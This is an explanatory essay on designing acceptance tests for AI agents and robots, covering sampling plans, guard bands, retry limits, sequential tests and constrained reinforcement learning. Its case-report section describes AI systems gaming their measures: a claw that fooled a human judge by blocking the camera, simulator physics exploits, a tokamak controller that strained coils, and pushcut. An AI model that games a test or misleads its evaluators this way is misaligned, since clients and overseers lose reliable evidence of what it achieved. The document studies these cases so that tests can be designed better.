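The three-plate test hardly distinguishes a good batch from a poor one. The 59-plate test stops nearly all the poor batches, but it also rejects 45% of batches with only 1% defective items. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* defines the consumer's risk as the chance of accepting a batch at a defect level the consumer finds unacceptable, and the producer's risk as the chance of rejecting a batch at the agreed acceptable level. If the acceptable level is 3% and the unacceptable level is 10%, the 52-item plan has a producer's risk of 7% and a consumer's risk of 22%. The client can reduce both risks only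 by testing more items.

An AI agent that has to pass the test is in the producer's position. Even an agent with a good process will often fail a strict test, so the client should decide in advance whether the agent may try again.

NIST stresses that the main purpose of a sampling plan is to decide whether a batch is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate its quality. An agent that passes the 52-item plan hasn't shown that the batch's defect rate is at most 3 in 52. The plan also assumes a random sample from a finished batch, but the coating agent knows, while making the plates, which ones will count. The client can come closer to meeting this assumption by choosing which of the delivered plates count.

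Counting passes also discards information, because a plate at 50.1 µm counts the same as one at 51.9 µm. If plate thickness follows a normal distribution, the client can use the measurements themselves. With ten plates, the client can be 95% confident that at least 95% of all plates have a thickness within 3.38 sample standard deviations of the sample mean. If the ten plates average 50 µm with a standard deviation of 0.5 µm, that range is 48.3 to 51.7 µm, which is inside the tolerance. Ten measurements then support a claim that would take 59 passes with no failures, provided the normal distribution also describes the tails, which ten plates can't confirm.

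### Measurement error and guard bands

We take the coating gauge's accuracy of about 1 µm to mean that its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 µm, so about 95% of readings fall within 1 µm of the true thickness.

A spot that is 2.5 µm too thick is outside the tolerance of ±2 µm. It still passes if the gauge reads at least 0.5 µm too low, which happens 16% of the time. If the agent may take five readings and report the best one, the chance that at least one of them passes is

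1 − 0.84⁵ = 58%

If the agent has to report the average of the five readings instead, the standard deviation of the error falls to 0.22 µm and the spot passes only 1.3% of the time. Averaging doesn't help if the gauge is badly calibrated and all five readings are wrong by the same amount.

A guard band is a margin between the tolerance limit and a stricter limit for the readings. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), explains why one may be necessary. If the client accepts every reading within the tolerance, the chance of a wrong decision near a limit can be as high as 50%. If measurement errors are normally distributed, a guard band of two standard deviations of the error reduces the chance of accepting a bad item to at most 2.3%.

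For the coating, this narrows the range to 49 to 51 µm. The spot that is 2.5 µm too thick now passes 0.1% of the time on one reading and 0.7% with the best of five. Spots just outside the tolerance pass more often, 2.3% of the time on one reading and 11% with the best of five, so the client still has to specify the number of readings and how the agent combines them.

Guard bands also reject good work. A spot that is 1.2 µm thicker than the target is within tolerance but passes only 34% of the time. The problem grows with the number of readings. Even if the coating were exactly 50 µm thick at all 27 points, the readings would all fall between 49 and 51 µm only 28% of the time. Without the guard band, they would all pass 99.8% of the time.

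The client can avoid most of these false rejections by having the agent average four readings at each point. The standard deviation falls to 0.25 µm, so the guard band shrinks to 0.5 µm and the accepted range widens to 48.5 to 51.5 µm. The perfect coating then passes almost every time, but the agent must take 108 readings. Alternatively, the client can require a better gauge. One rule that OIML describes for verifying measuring instruments uses no guard band but requires the expanded uncertainty (two standard deviations) to be at most a third of the permitted error. The coating gauge would fail that rule because its expanded uncertainty of 1 µm is half of the permitted 2 µm.

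Standards for calibration weights both limit the uncertainty and use a guard band. *GUM-LPU uncertainty evaluation* (Greenwood, Bosnjakovic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 2 kg weight of a high accuracy class. Its permitted error is 3 mg, but because the uncertainty is 1 mg, the laboratory accepts the weight only if the measured error is at most 2 mg.

A guard band can also protect the person or agent under test. In an OIML example, police use a radar whose standard uncertainty is 2% of the measured speed. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, they issue a ticket only if the radar reads 107 km/h or more. A client might want a similar margin before scrapping an expensive part. For a constraint that prevents damage, such as a maximum voltage, the margin should be on the other side of the limit, so that the agent stops while there is still doubt about whether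 the limit has been exceeded.

### Retrying until a pass

An agent with a bad process can also pass by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance of at least one pass in 12 attempts is

1 − 0.9¹² = 72%

The chance of passing by luck is 98.5% in 40 attempts, and with no limit on attempts the agent eventually passes. A sample limit therefore caps this chance, although 72% is still high.

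The coating specification allows this kind of retrying, since any run of three good plates counts. If the machine coats half its plates well, there is a 12.5% chance that the first three are all good, but a 58% chance that a run of three good plates appears somewhere in the 12. A machine that coats 80% of its plates well passes 98% of the time. If the client learns only that the agent passed within 12 plates, the lower confidence limit for the machine's success rate is 0.14, compared with 0.29 if the client knows that the first three plates were all good.

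Trying again is often legitimate, because the trials are meant for improving the recipe, and an agent that changes it after every failure may be doing that. To separate improvement from luck, the client can require the agent to repeat the test once on new specimens after its first pass, and count only the second result. The process with a 10% chance per attempt then passes only about 7% of the time (72% × 10%), while a recipe that has improved will probably pass again.

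Alternatively, the client could make each attempt harder to pass by luck. To keep the overall chance of a lucky pass at 5% over 12 attempts, each attempt could have only a 0.4% chance, which for most physical tests requires testing many more specimens. In either case, the agent should report every attempt, because one pass in 12 attempts is much weaker evidence than one pass in a single attempt.

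The sample limit also restricts what the client can learn. Even if all 12 plates are good, the lower confidence limit for the proportion of good plates is only 0.74. If an agent is told to demonstrate 95% reliability at 95% confidence by counting good plates, and can use at most 12, it can't succeed however well the machine works. The agent should point this out before using any plates.

A tight limit might also encourage the agent to stop early. Once three plates in a row have passed, another plate can't improve the verdict but might reveal a fault. This prediction is based on the incentives and needs to be tested against how many experiments agents actually choose to run. The client can reduce this risk by setting a minimum number of plates as well as a maximum.

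### Sequential tests

The figure of 59 plates applies only if the client chose that number in advance. Someone who checks the results every few trials and stops when they look good has several chances to be misled. With normally distributed data, testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches gives a false positive about 14% of the time.

A sequential test allows for these repeated checks. Abraham Wald developed the classic version in the 1940s. It keeps a running score of how much better one hypothesis fits the results than the other. Suppose a coating machine is good if 95% of its plates pass and bad if only 70% do, and the client accepts about a 5% risk of error each way. Each passing plate adds ln(0.95/0.70) = 0.31 to the score, and each failing plate adds ln(0.05/0.30) = −1.79. The client accepts the machine if the score reaches 2.94 and rejects it if the score falls to −2.94.

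The client therefore accepts after ten good plates in a row, and each failure adds about six good plates to that requirement. The client rejects after two failures in the first four plates. A good machine passes its first ten plates 60% of the time, so the test is often short. With a limit of 12 plates, however, 11 passes and one failure leave the score at 1.57, and the agent should report the test as undecided.

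Comparing two robot policies is harder, because both success rates are unknown. In a pancake task reported by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 runs and another in 11 of 17, but their analysis still gave an 11% probability that the second policy was better. According to *Physical AI*, an experimenter needs about 356 trials of each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% at the 5% significance level.

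Most robot experiments are much smaller, so researchers are tempted to add a few trials when the result is unclear. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) point out that adding trials to a fixed-sample test and running it again is p-hacking, which produces false positives. In their simulations, repeatedly running a standard fixed-sample test raised the false positive rate above the test's permitted limit.

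Their alternative, called STEP, works as follows:

1. The evaluator chooses a maximum number of trials per policy and an acceptable risk of wrongly declaring the new policy better, such as 5%.
2. STEP divides that risk evenly over the possible stopping points.
3. A program calculates in advance how likely each pair of success counts would be if the policies were equally good. It marks as many pairs as possible as decisive without exceeding the risk allowed so far.
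4. After each pair of trials, the evaluator looks up the current counts and either declares a winner or continues. If the counts are still indecisive at the maximum, there is no winner.

On real robots, the number of trials needed to distinguish two policies depended strongly on the difference in their success rates. Two versions of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of their 50 trials. STEP and two older sequential methods would have detected the difference after 17 to 23 trials of each version. In two carrot-placing comparisons, the success rates differed by only eight or nine percentage points, and none of the methods reached a decision after 100 trials of each policy. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the older sequential methods.

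Later work reduces the number of trials needed by scoring how far a robot got. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends rigorous policy comparison from pass-or-fail results to more general measures. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a sequential test on graded scores that reduced hardware trials by about 45%. In one case, 18 trials established a difference that would have taken 80 pass-or-fail trials. The survey adds that an experimenter who stops early should report a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stays valid whenever the experiment stops.

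The same methods could suit an agent that chooses its own number of trials, since they let it stop early without raising the risk of a false pass. But the stated risk holds only if the record is complete, so the agent must not be able to discard a bad run as a setup error. Graded scores also bring back the problem of proxies, because a robot can score well on progress without completing the task.

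### Criteria on the mean and on every piece

The coating test requires all 27 readings to be within tolerance, but a client could instead require only that their mean be within tolerance. The table shows how three machines would do if thickness followed a normal distribution from point to point and the gauge had no error.

| Machine | Share of points within tolerance | Mean of 27 passes | All 27 pass |
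| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centred on 50 µm, standard deviation 0.6 µm | 99.9% | almost always | 98% |
| Centred on 51.5 µm, standard deviation 0.6 µm | 80% | almost always | 0.2% |
| Centred on 50 µm, standard deviation 3 µm | 50% | 99.9% | almost never |

The third machine passes on its mean although half its points are out of tolerance, as can happen with a target set in expectation. That could be acceptable if the client cared only about how much coating material the machine used, but an acceptable mean doesn't prevent rust. The choice of averaging rule alone can determine whether a part passes, as it did for an X-ray mirror in one laboratory study.

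More readings make the mean more precise without changing the standard, but they make a rule that every reading must pass stricter, because each reading is another chance to fail. If each point independently has a 99% chance of passing, all nine points on one plate pass 91% of the time, but all 27 on three plates pass only 76% of the time. An agent that chooses how many points to measure therefore has a reason to measure few. A client who finds the rule too strict can allow a fixed number of failures, as acceptance sampling does, or limit both the mean and the spread.

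Robot researchers often use the mean without explaining why. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), for example, calculates confidence intervals for a policy's average score, which may measure success or partial completion. An average completion of 0.8 could come from a robot that finishes 80% of its tasks and makes no progress on the rest, or from one that completes 80% of every task and never finishes any.

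The risk of accepting a bad part can likewise be assessed for a single item or on average over many, and OIML treats the two separately. Suppose the true errors of a batch of parts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 µm, so that 4.6% of the parts are outside a tolerance of ±2 µm. If the client inspects them with the coating gauge and uses no guard band, 1.3% of the accepted parts are out of tolerance. But an accepted part that reads exactly 2 µm too thick has a 19% chance of being out of tolerance. The average may be enough for a client buying thousands of washers, but a client installing a single critical part needs assurance about that part.

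## Case reports: robots and hardware that met the measure and missed the task

A client can get the sample size, the guard band and the number of retries right and still accept a useless result if the test measures the wrong thing. Robotics and hardware researchers have recorded examples for about thirty years. Most are old, and most come from simulations, but unlike the theory, they show what a particular measure left out and what the researchers changed afterwards.

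### Where the cases come from

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Joel Lehman and colleagues, first published in 2018) gathered stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. The 2020 article by Krakovna and colleagues that defined specification gaming added cases from reinforcement learning. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presented 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, 16 of them new. These collections are not independent, since Lehman and Krakovna also co-wrote *AI Finds A Way*.

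These cases don't show how common such failures are. Dharna and colleagues asked researchers, through social media and their own contacts, for stories in which an AI system surprised its creators, especially in ways that might be unsafe. They did not collect ordinary successes, so there is no count to compare the failures with. Unnoticed failures are missing too, and they may matter more to a client. A video of a humanoid sliding along on its hips clearly shows that something is wrong, but a plate with nine thick patches looks like a coated plate. The recorded cases are therefore probably more absurd than the typical failure.

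The cases also have no controls. Nobody retrained the claw or the stacking arm with a pass mark instead of the graded reward, so the cases can't show that the graded reward caused the failures. The explanations are sometimes guesses, too. In a 2020 experiment, Michael Dennis and colleagues tried to create hard but possible conditions by having an algorithm disturb two simulated robots and rewarding it for widening the gap between their scores. The algorithm seemed to disturb one robot much more than the other, but the researchers never fully worked out how it told them apart.

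Evidence from physical equipment is especially limited. An AI system acted on real hardware in only two of the 26 anecdotes, and both stories were already public. A single case can still refute a general claim, such as that a clear success test is enough to prevent gaming.

### Older cases in simulation

The oldest case here is from 1994, when Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to walk fast. As Dharna and colleagues retell it, he measured the horizontal speed of each creature's centre of mass, and the search produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over. A uniform pole ten metres tall moves its centre of mass five metres sideways just by toppling. Measuring speed only after each creature has settled removes this advantage.

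In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to grasp one Lego block and stack it on another. Krakovna and colleagues trace the example of an arm that flipped the block instead to this work. If both blocks are equally tall, the bottom face of a flipped block is as high as that of a stacked one. The height measure therefore scored the two results equally, and flipping is easier. A flipped block would also have met a pass mark of one block's height. Popov and colleagues still report policies that grasp and stack blocks robustly.

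A human judge can miss a requirement just as a formula can. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train robots on tasks that people can recognise but can't easily write down as a reward. In their method, a person watches two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network learns to predict these choices by assigning each clip a total reward R, so that

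P(the person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

A second network controls the robot and learns to maximise the predicted reward.

In one of the team's tasks, a simulated claw had to grasp an object. According to the team's blog post, which Dharna and colleagues quote, the system placed the claw between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The formula suggests why training did not correct this. A judge who can't tell the fake grasp from a real one picks each about half the time, so the two earn equal rewards, and the fake grasp takes much less skill.

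Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless judges by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, but the people judging the claw made a consistent mistake. They also found that collecting judgements throughout training stops a robot from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. In the claw's case the weakness was in the camera view, so more judgements from the same camera would have repeated the mistake.

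The team added visual cues that made depth easier to see. If the cues let a judge pick the real grasp nine times in ten, the formula gives the real grasp a reward ln 9 ≈ 2.2 higher than the other, which makes it worth learning.

### Errors in the simulator

In other cases the measure was reasonable, but the simulated world allowed things the real world does not. In 2020, Bowen Baker and colleagues trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders' goal was to stay hidden from the seekers. In the first version the playing area had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers then enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it.

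The agents went on to exploit the simulator's physics. Seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them past the hiders' defences, because the simulator let agents propel themselves without touching the ground. Hiders pushed ramps into a corner at an angle that sent the ramps through the wall and out of the game.

An invariant check tests something physics requires of any valid result, and it could have caught both tricks. Surfing breaks conservation of momentum, and a solid ramp can't leave a closed room. Such checks can also catch a motor model that creates energy. They are useful because the designer can write them without predicting how an agent will try to win.

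Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated walker that exploited a simulator bug to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. They argue that such cases matter outside simulation too, because the underlying problem is a designer's wrong assumption about what can happen, and designers also make such mistakes with real equipment.

A simulated walker can also exploit a gap in the rules while obeying the simulated physics. Humanoid simulations usually end a trial when the torso drops below a set height. Sumeet Batra and colleagues (2024) removed that limit while searching for gaits that ranged from constant foot contact to almost none. They had assumed that zero foot contact was impossible. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to propel itself on its hips, with its feet barely touching the ground. In a 2015 experiment, a six-legged robot had achieved similarly low foot contact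 by turning upside down.

Of these cases, the humanoid comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the usual version of the task has the limit and this one does not. But the outcomes were bound to differ, since the limit ends the trial before a fallen humanoid can move far.

Designers now plan for such exploits. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) describes training a robot policy inside a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. The reward rises as the predicted scene gets closer to a picture of the goal, such as one block on top of another. Because the world model makes errors, the method limits how many steps ahead the policy practises and keeps it close to its earlier behaviour.

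David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber encountered this problem in 2018 when they trained a controller for the video game Doom inside a world model. The controller learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting. These moves earned a high score in the world model but would fail in the real game.

### Real hardware: a radio and a fusion machine

Working on real hardware avoids simulator bugs, but it also lets the surroundings affect the result. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that turns a steady power supply into a regular wave. The algorithm set switches that connected components such as transistors on a real circuit board. Bird and Layzell left out capacitors, which normally set an oscillator's rhythm, to see whether the algorithm could find another way to set it.

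Circuits earned points for producing any signal, for coming close to 25 kHz, and for keeping their frequency steady. One got a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. It turned out to be a radio receiver that used the metal tracks on the board as an aerial and amplified radio waves from nearby computers.

The scoring program sampled each output for only 2 ms, which is 50 cycles at 25 kHz, and some of the radio signals stayed steady for that long. Dharna and colleagues do not report a fix. A longer sample might have exposed the problem, and so might a second test with the computers switched off. The second test matters more to a client who buys such a circuit, because the client will use it away from those computers. Instrument settings need a similar test if an agent tunes the instrument in one room and somebody will use the settings in another.

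The other case on real equipment is more recent and could have been expensive. A tokamak is a fusion machine that holds very hot gas, called plasma, in place with magnetic coils. In work published in 2022, researchers from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network to control the coils. Martin Riedmiller, one of the project's leaders, later said in an interview that an early controller held the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible.

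The controller did this with coils that serve another purpose, and using them put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists feared the strategy would eventually break something and asked the team not to use it again. The team retrained the controller after removing its access to those coils, and the new version controlled the plasma without the strain.

Plasma stability was a sound measure, but the specification lacked a limit on mechanical load, which a human engineer would not have needed to be told. Removing the coils was a blunter fix than adding that limit. The first controller would have passed a test that required only two seconds of stability. The physicists recognised the danger because they learned which coils the controller was using. If they had seen only a report of the plasma's stability, the result would have looked like an unqualified success.

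### Pushcut

In the newest robot case, *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) trained vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The models first copied demonstrations and then practised in simulation, where each attempt earned a reward of 1 if it completed the task and 0 if it did not. The simulated practice raised the average success rate from 38.3% to 68.8% on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks.

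One task was to move a can next to a pot. In the demonstrations, the robot grasped the can, carried it over and put it down. After practice, the model pushed the can into place instead. This passed because the test checked only where the can ended up. Li and colleagues named the behaviour "pushcut" and presented it as a discovery.

Their training method compares several attempts from the same starting point. The credit for an attempt is

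(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts, four by grasping and four by pushing. One grasp and three pushes succeed. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each success gets a credit of +1 and each failure gets −1. Grasping averages −0.5 and pushing averages +0.5, so training makes pushing more likely. The demonstrations no longer influence training, because the reward doesn't specify how the can should move.

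Li and colleagues had also deliberately widened the search to find new solutions, even if they did not have this one in mind. Copying demonstrations tends to leave a model with a narrow range of behavior, so they made its actions more random during practice and let training raise the probability of rare actions faster.

A pass-or-fail reward stops changing the model once the robot passes nearly every time. If all eight attempts in a group succeed, they all get the same reward, so the method learns nothing from comparing them and discards the group. A graded reward for speed would have kept favouring faster attempts. But even with a pass-or-fail reward, the robot may already have stopped grasping by the time it passes that often.

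### Whether pushcut is gaming

Whether pushcut counts as specification gaming depends on the definition. If the intended outcome was just a can beside the pot, it is not gaming as Krakovna and colleagues define it. It could be gaming under the broader definition in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, because every demonstration showed a grasp and nobody intended a push.

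The disagreement matters less once somebody says what the can is for. Pushing an empty can across a smooth table does no harm, but pushing a full, open one may spill it. A robot also can't push a can over a raised edge or onto a shelf. If the next step is to pour from the can, the robot will need to pick it up anyway.

An experimenter could test the trained policy with full cans, rougher surfaces and obstacles. If the policy goes back to grasping when pushing would fail, pushing was a sensible choice for the easy case. If it keeps pushing, the training has replaced a more general skill with a narrower one, and the higher success rate doesn't reflect that loss.

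People also use success rates to judge a robot's general abilities, so someone who reads that a robot moves cans reliably may conclude that it grasps them reliably. *dVLA-RL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised another model's success on the same can task by 47.5 percentage points. That number would be the same whether the model had become better at grasping the cans or had started pushing them.

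*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) evaluates robots that pick one object from several, using three separate measures. An attempt succeeds only if the robot is holding the requested object at the end. The study also records whether the robot grasped any object at any time, and whether its gripper finished within 5 cm of the requested one. A robot that only pushed the requested object could meet the 5 cm measure but would fail the other two.

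Adding a grasp to the success test for the can would rule out pushcut, but it may be the wrong fix. A client worried about spills would do better to measure spills directly, because a grasp requirement would fail harmless pushes and pass a robot that grips the can firmly and tips it over. Pushcut is a legitimate way to move an empty can if moving it was the whole task. But it is poor evidence that the robot has learned to handle cans, and the success test alone can't distinguish that skill from merely moving the can.

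### Graded rewards and success tests

The table sets the main cases side by side.

| Case | What was measured | What the system did | Maximised or pass mark | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falling creatures, 1994, simulated | Horizontal speed of the centre of mass | Grew tall and fell over | Maximised | Measure after the creature settles |
| Evolved oscillator, 2002, real circuit | Any signal, closeness to 25 kHz, steadiness over 2 ms | Amplified radio waves from nearby computers | Maximised | None reported |
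| Stacking arm, 2017, simulated | Height of the block's underside | Flipped the block | Maximised | Check orientation and position too |
| Claw, 2017, simulated | A person's choices between video clips | Put the claw between camera and object | Maximised | Visual cues for depth |
| Hide-and-seek, 2020, simulated | Whether the hiders stayed hidden | Ran away, surfed on boxes, pushed ramps through walls | Pass or fail | Walls and a penalty, which stopped the running away |
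| Two disturbed robots, 2020, simulated | Gap between the robots' scores | Seemed to disturb one robot more | Maximised | None reported |
| Tokamak, 2022, real machine | Stability of the plasma | Strained the machine with coils meant for other purposes | Maximised | Removed those coils from its control |
| Humanoid, 2024, simulated | Variety of gaits | Moved on its hips | Maximised | None needed; the usual height limit prevents it |
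| Pushcut, 2025, simulated | Whether the can ended in the right place | Pushed the can instead of grasping it | Pass or fail | None; presented as a discovery |

Seven of the nine systems maximised a graded score, but this doesn't show that graded scores are more dangerous. As Li and colleagues note, robot training has traditionally relied on hand-made rewards for partial progress, so most failures would involve graded rewards even if these failed at the same rate as other criteria.

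In most of these cases, a pass mark on the same measure would not have rejected the bad result. The flipped block was as high as a stacked one, the fake grasp convinced the judge, the radio scored almost full marks, and the first tokamak controller kept the plasma stable. Each measure omitted a requirement that would still have been missing if the system had stopped at "good enough".

A lenient pass mark could still help if the intended solution is easier to find than an exploit, because the search would then probably stop at the intended solution. In the block and claw cases, the exploit was easier to find, because flipping a block takes less skill than stacking it and covering an object takes less skill than grasping it.

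The repairs support this reading. The researchers changed what the judge could see, closed off the playing area, or removed the coils. None of them replaced a graded reward with a pass mark on the same quantity.

Maximising is more clearly the problem when a reward can accumulate without end. The standard example, which Dharna and colleagues also retell, is a boat-racing video game. OpenAI researchers trained an agent on the game's score, which gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing and catching fire. It scored 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race. A pass mark for crossing the finish line would not have rewarded this behaviour. Similarly, a robot rewarded for every item it picks up could keep dropping and picking up the same one, but it would have no reason to do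 this if it were instructed to put 20 different items in the box.

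## Robot training experiments: numerical limits in place of weighted rewards

The tokamak team took coils away from its controller because the training had no limit on mechanical load. Designers can build such limits into training from the start. Researchers have tested this mainly on walking robots. The usual alternative there is to penalize each unwanted effect and tune the penalties by trial and error.

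### Weights and limits

In the usual approach, the robot maximises a weighted sum:

R = R_task − w₁c₁ − w₂c₂ − … − w_K c_K

R_task rewards the main task, such as walking at a commanded speed. Each c measures something the designer wants to reduce, such as foot slip or joint torque (the twisting force of a motor), and its weight w sets how much it counts.

The motors of Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, should not apply more than 3 newton metres (Nm) of torque, and a designer can use that number directly as a limit in training. A reward weight can't be taken from the robot's physical limits in this way. *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality* (2025), for example, penalises the squared joint torques of another four-legged robot, ANYmal, with a weight of 0.000025. Nobody can tell from this weight alone how much torque the trained robot will use, because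 that depends on every other term in the reward.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a designer wants to limit a robot's torque τ to 3 Nm. On flat ground the task reward is 10τ − τ², which is highest at 5 Nm. Subtracting a penalty of wτ moves the best torque to (10 − w)/2, so a weight of 4 brings it down to 3 Nm. On a steep slope, where torque is more useful, the task reward might be 14τ − τ², and the same weight would give 5 Nm. The designer would need a weight of 8 there, but calculating it requires the formula for the task reward, which real designers don't know.

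Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the limit as a limit:

maximise J(π) subject to Cₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for every k

Here π is the robot's policy, J is its expected total reward, Cₖ is its expected total cost of type k, and dₖ is the limit on that cost. The cost can be a physical quantity, such as energy in joules. It can also be a count of the times the torque exceeds 3 Nm, in which case the designer limits how often that happens.

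### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method finds the weights during training. It combines the reward and the limits into one expression, in which each limit has an adjustable weight λₖ, called a multiplier:

L = J(π) − Σ λₖ (Cₖ(π) − dₖ)

Training then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy, usually in simulation, and estimate its reward and costs.
2. Adjust the policy a little to increase L, treating the multipliers as fixed.
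3. Change each multiplier to max(0, λₖ + β(Cₖ − dₖ)), where β is a small step size. The multiplier rises if the policy exceeds the limit and falls if the policy is within it.
4. Start again with the new policy and multipliers.

In the flat-ground example, suppose the multiplier starts at 0, β is 1, and the policy reaches the best torque in every round. The torque goes from 5 Nm to 4, 3.5 and 3.25, while the multiplier goes from 0 to 2, 3 and 3.5. The torque settles at 3 Nm and the multiplier at 4. On the slope, the torque also settles at 3 Nm, but the multiplier settles at 8.

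When a robot is comfortably within a limit, the multiplier falls to zero and training stops penalising that quantity, whereas a fixed weight would keep penalising it. The robot therefore learns to keep the quantity within the limit rather than minimise it, while still maximising the task reward.

However, training can fail when a limit is impossible to meet. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) required a simulated agent never to touch the ground. The limit's multiplier kept growing until the agent's performance collapsed, and performance did not recover when they replaced the limit with a feasible one. They avoided the collapse by rescaling the multipliers so that none could grow without bound.

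### Searching for weights

Roy and colleagues also measured how hard it is to find good weights by trial and error. Their agent had to reach a goal in a small video-game arena while meeting up to three requirements: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time, and have energy left 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained one agent for every combination.

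With only the marker requirement, several of the seven weights worked well. With the marker and lava requirements, only 2 of 49 agents met both and did well at reaching the goal. With all three requirements, none of the 343 agents did. This shows that good weights are rare, though a finer search might have found some for all three requirements.

The Lagrangian method handled each requirement well on its own. When the researchers imposed five at once, the agent met all five but failed to reach the goal. Although it was still rewarded for doing the task, it had settled into a trivial behaviour that kept it within the limits. The researchers then added a sixth requirement, to reach the goal in 99% of episodes, and the agent learned to meet all six.

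These agents trained for 10 million steps, while each agent in the weight search trained for 3 million, so the experiment does not compare the two approaches on equal terms.

### Legged robots

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023), Kim, Oh and colleagues trained controllers for seven simulated legged robots weighing 11 to 135 kg. They used three reward terms and eleven limits, and could copy the torque and speed limits directly from the files that describe each robot. The only reward weight they adjusted between robots was the one for torque, which ranged from 0.001 for the humanoid Atlas to 0.03 for the small four-legged Mini-cheetah. A weight that suits one robot is therefore a poor guide to the weight another needs.

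A smaller test started with a simulated robot that bumped its body, slipped and ignored the intended gait. Fixing these problems by adjusting reward weights took nine rounds of training. The researchers raised the weight on body contact from 1 to 100 to 10,000, and raising the gait weight made the feet slip slightly more. Fixing the problems with numerical limits took three rounds, one for each problem. The researchers did the tuning themselves and favoured one of the methods, so the ratio of nine to three is only a rough guide.

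On the four-legged robot Raibo, a controller with twelve reward terms, whose weights had been tuned for that robot, followed speed commands more closely than the one with limits. Kim and colleagues traced the difference to the speed reward formula, and using the same formula for both controllers nearly eliminated it. When they moved both set-ups to a robot twice as heavy without retuning, the controller with weights became much worse at following commands.

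Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) used a simpler method on the Solo-12 robot in *CaT*. Whenever the simulated robot exceeds a limit, the training program reduces all its future rewards by a fraction that grows with the size of the violation. If the fraction is 25%, ten violations leave about 6% of the later reward. On flat ground in simulation, the robot exceeded its 3 Nm torque limit 0.5% of the time and earned more reward than it did with an older constrained method, under which it exceeded the limit 8% of the time.

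The fraction of future reward that is cancelled has to start small. When the researchers cancelled all of it for the largest violations of any limit, the robot learned nothing. They suggest that such strict enforcement leaves too little room to explore.

This method can also encourage violations if the reward includes penalties. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that a violation shrinks the penalties along with the task reward. If a robot would receive 2 for its task and −3 for its power use, a violation that halves both raises its total from −1 to −0.5. The paper avoids this by making every reward term zero or positive.

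Chane-Sane and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments that directly compare a graded objective with a tolerance. One version of their controller earned more reward the more closely it followed the commanded speed. The other had a limit instead, a tolerance of 0.2 m/s around the commanded speed. They trained four policies of each kind and gave each policy ten attempts at each of four obstacles on the real robot.

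| Obstacle | Graded reward: success | Graded reward: time over torque limit | Tolerance: success | Tolerance: time over torque limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stairs, forwards | 100% | 0.08% | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% | 0.3% | 85% | 1.8% |
| Slope | 97.5% | 0.3% | 95% | 1.2% |
| Platform | 77.5% | 1.1% | 85% | 3.4% |
| Average | 79.4% | 0.5% | 90.6% | 1.7% |

The version with the tolerance succeeded more often but spent about three times as long over its torque limit. Nearly all the extra successes came from the sideways stairs, which the other version often did not attempt. The researchers suspect that the tolerance made the robot more likely to explore unsafe behaviour to meet it. With only four policies of each kind, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that requiring a set level of task performance can make an agent exceed its other limits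 more.

### Humanoids in 2026

Humanoids have less room for error because they fall more easily. In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the Lagrangian method to BRUCE, a humanoid 70 cm tall. They limited its motors to 60 joules over a 24-second walk at 0.1 m/s, an average of 2.5 watts. They also trained controllers with an energy penalty instead of a limit, using weights that spanned three orders of magnitude. Low weights barely reduced energy use, high weights made the robot fall, and none gave a satisfactory balance. They report that, on the real robot, the controller trained with the limit used about 2.3 times less energy than the one trained with a penalty.

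The researchers wanted the robot to use as little energy as possible. No data sheet supplied this limit, so they had to search for a value the robot could achieve, which took about four hours each time. Faster walking needed new limits, 70 joules at 0.15 m/s and 80 joules at 0.2 m/s. A limit saves guesswork when the hardware or the client supplies the number. When the goal is "as little as possible", the designer still has to search, but for a value in joules rather than a reward weight.

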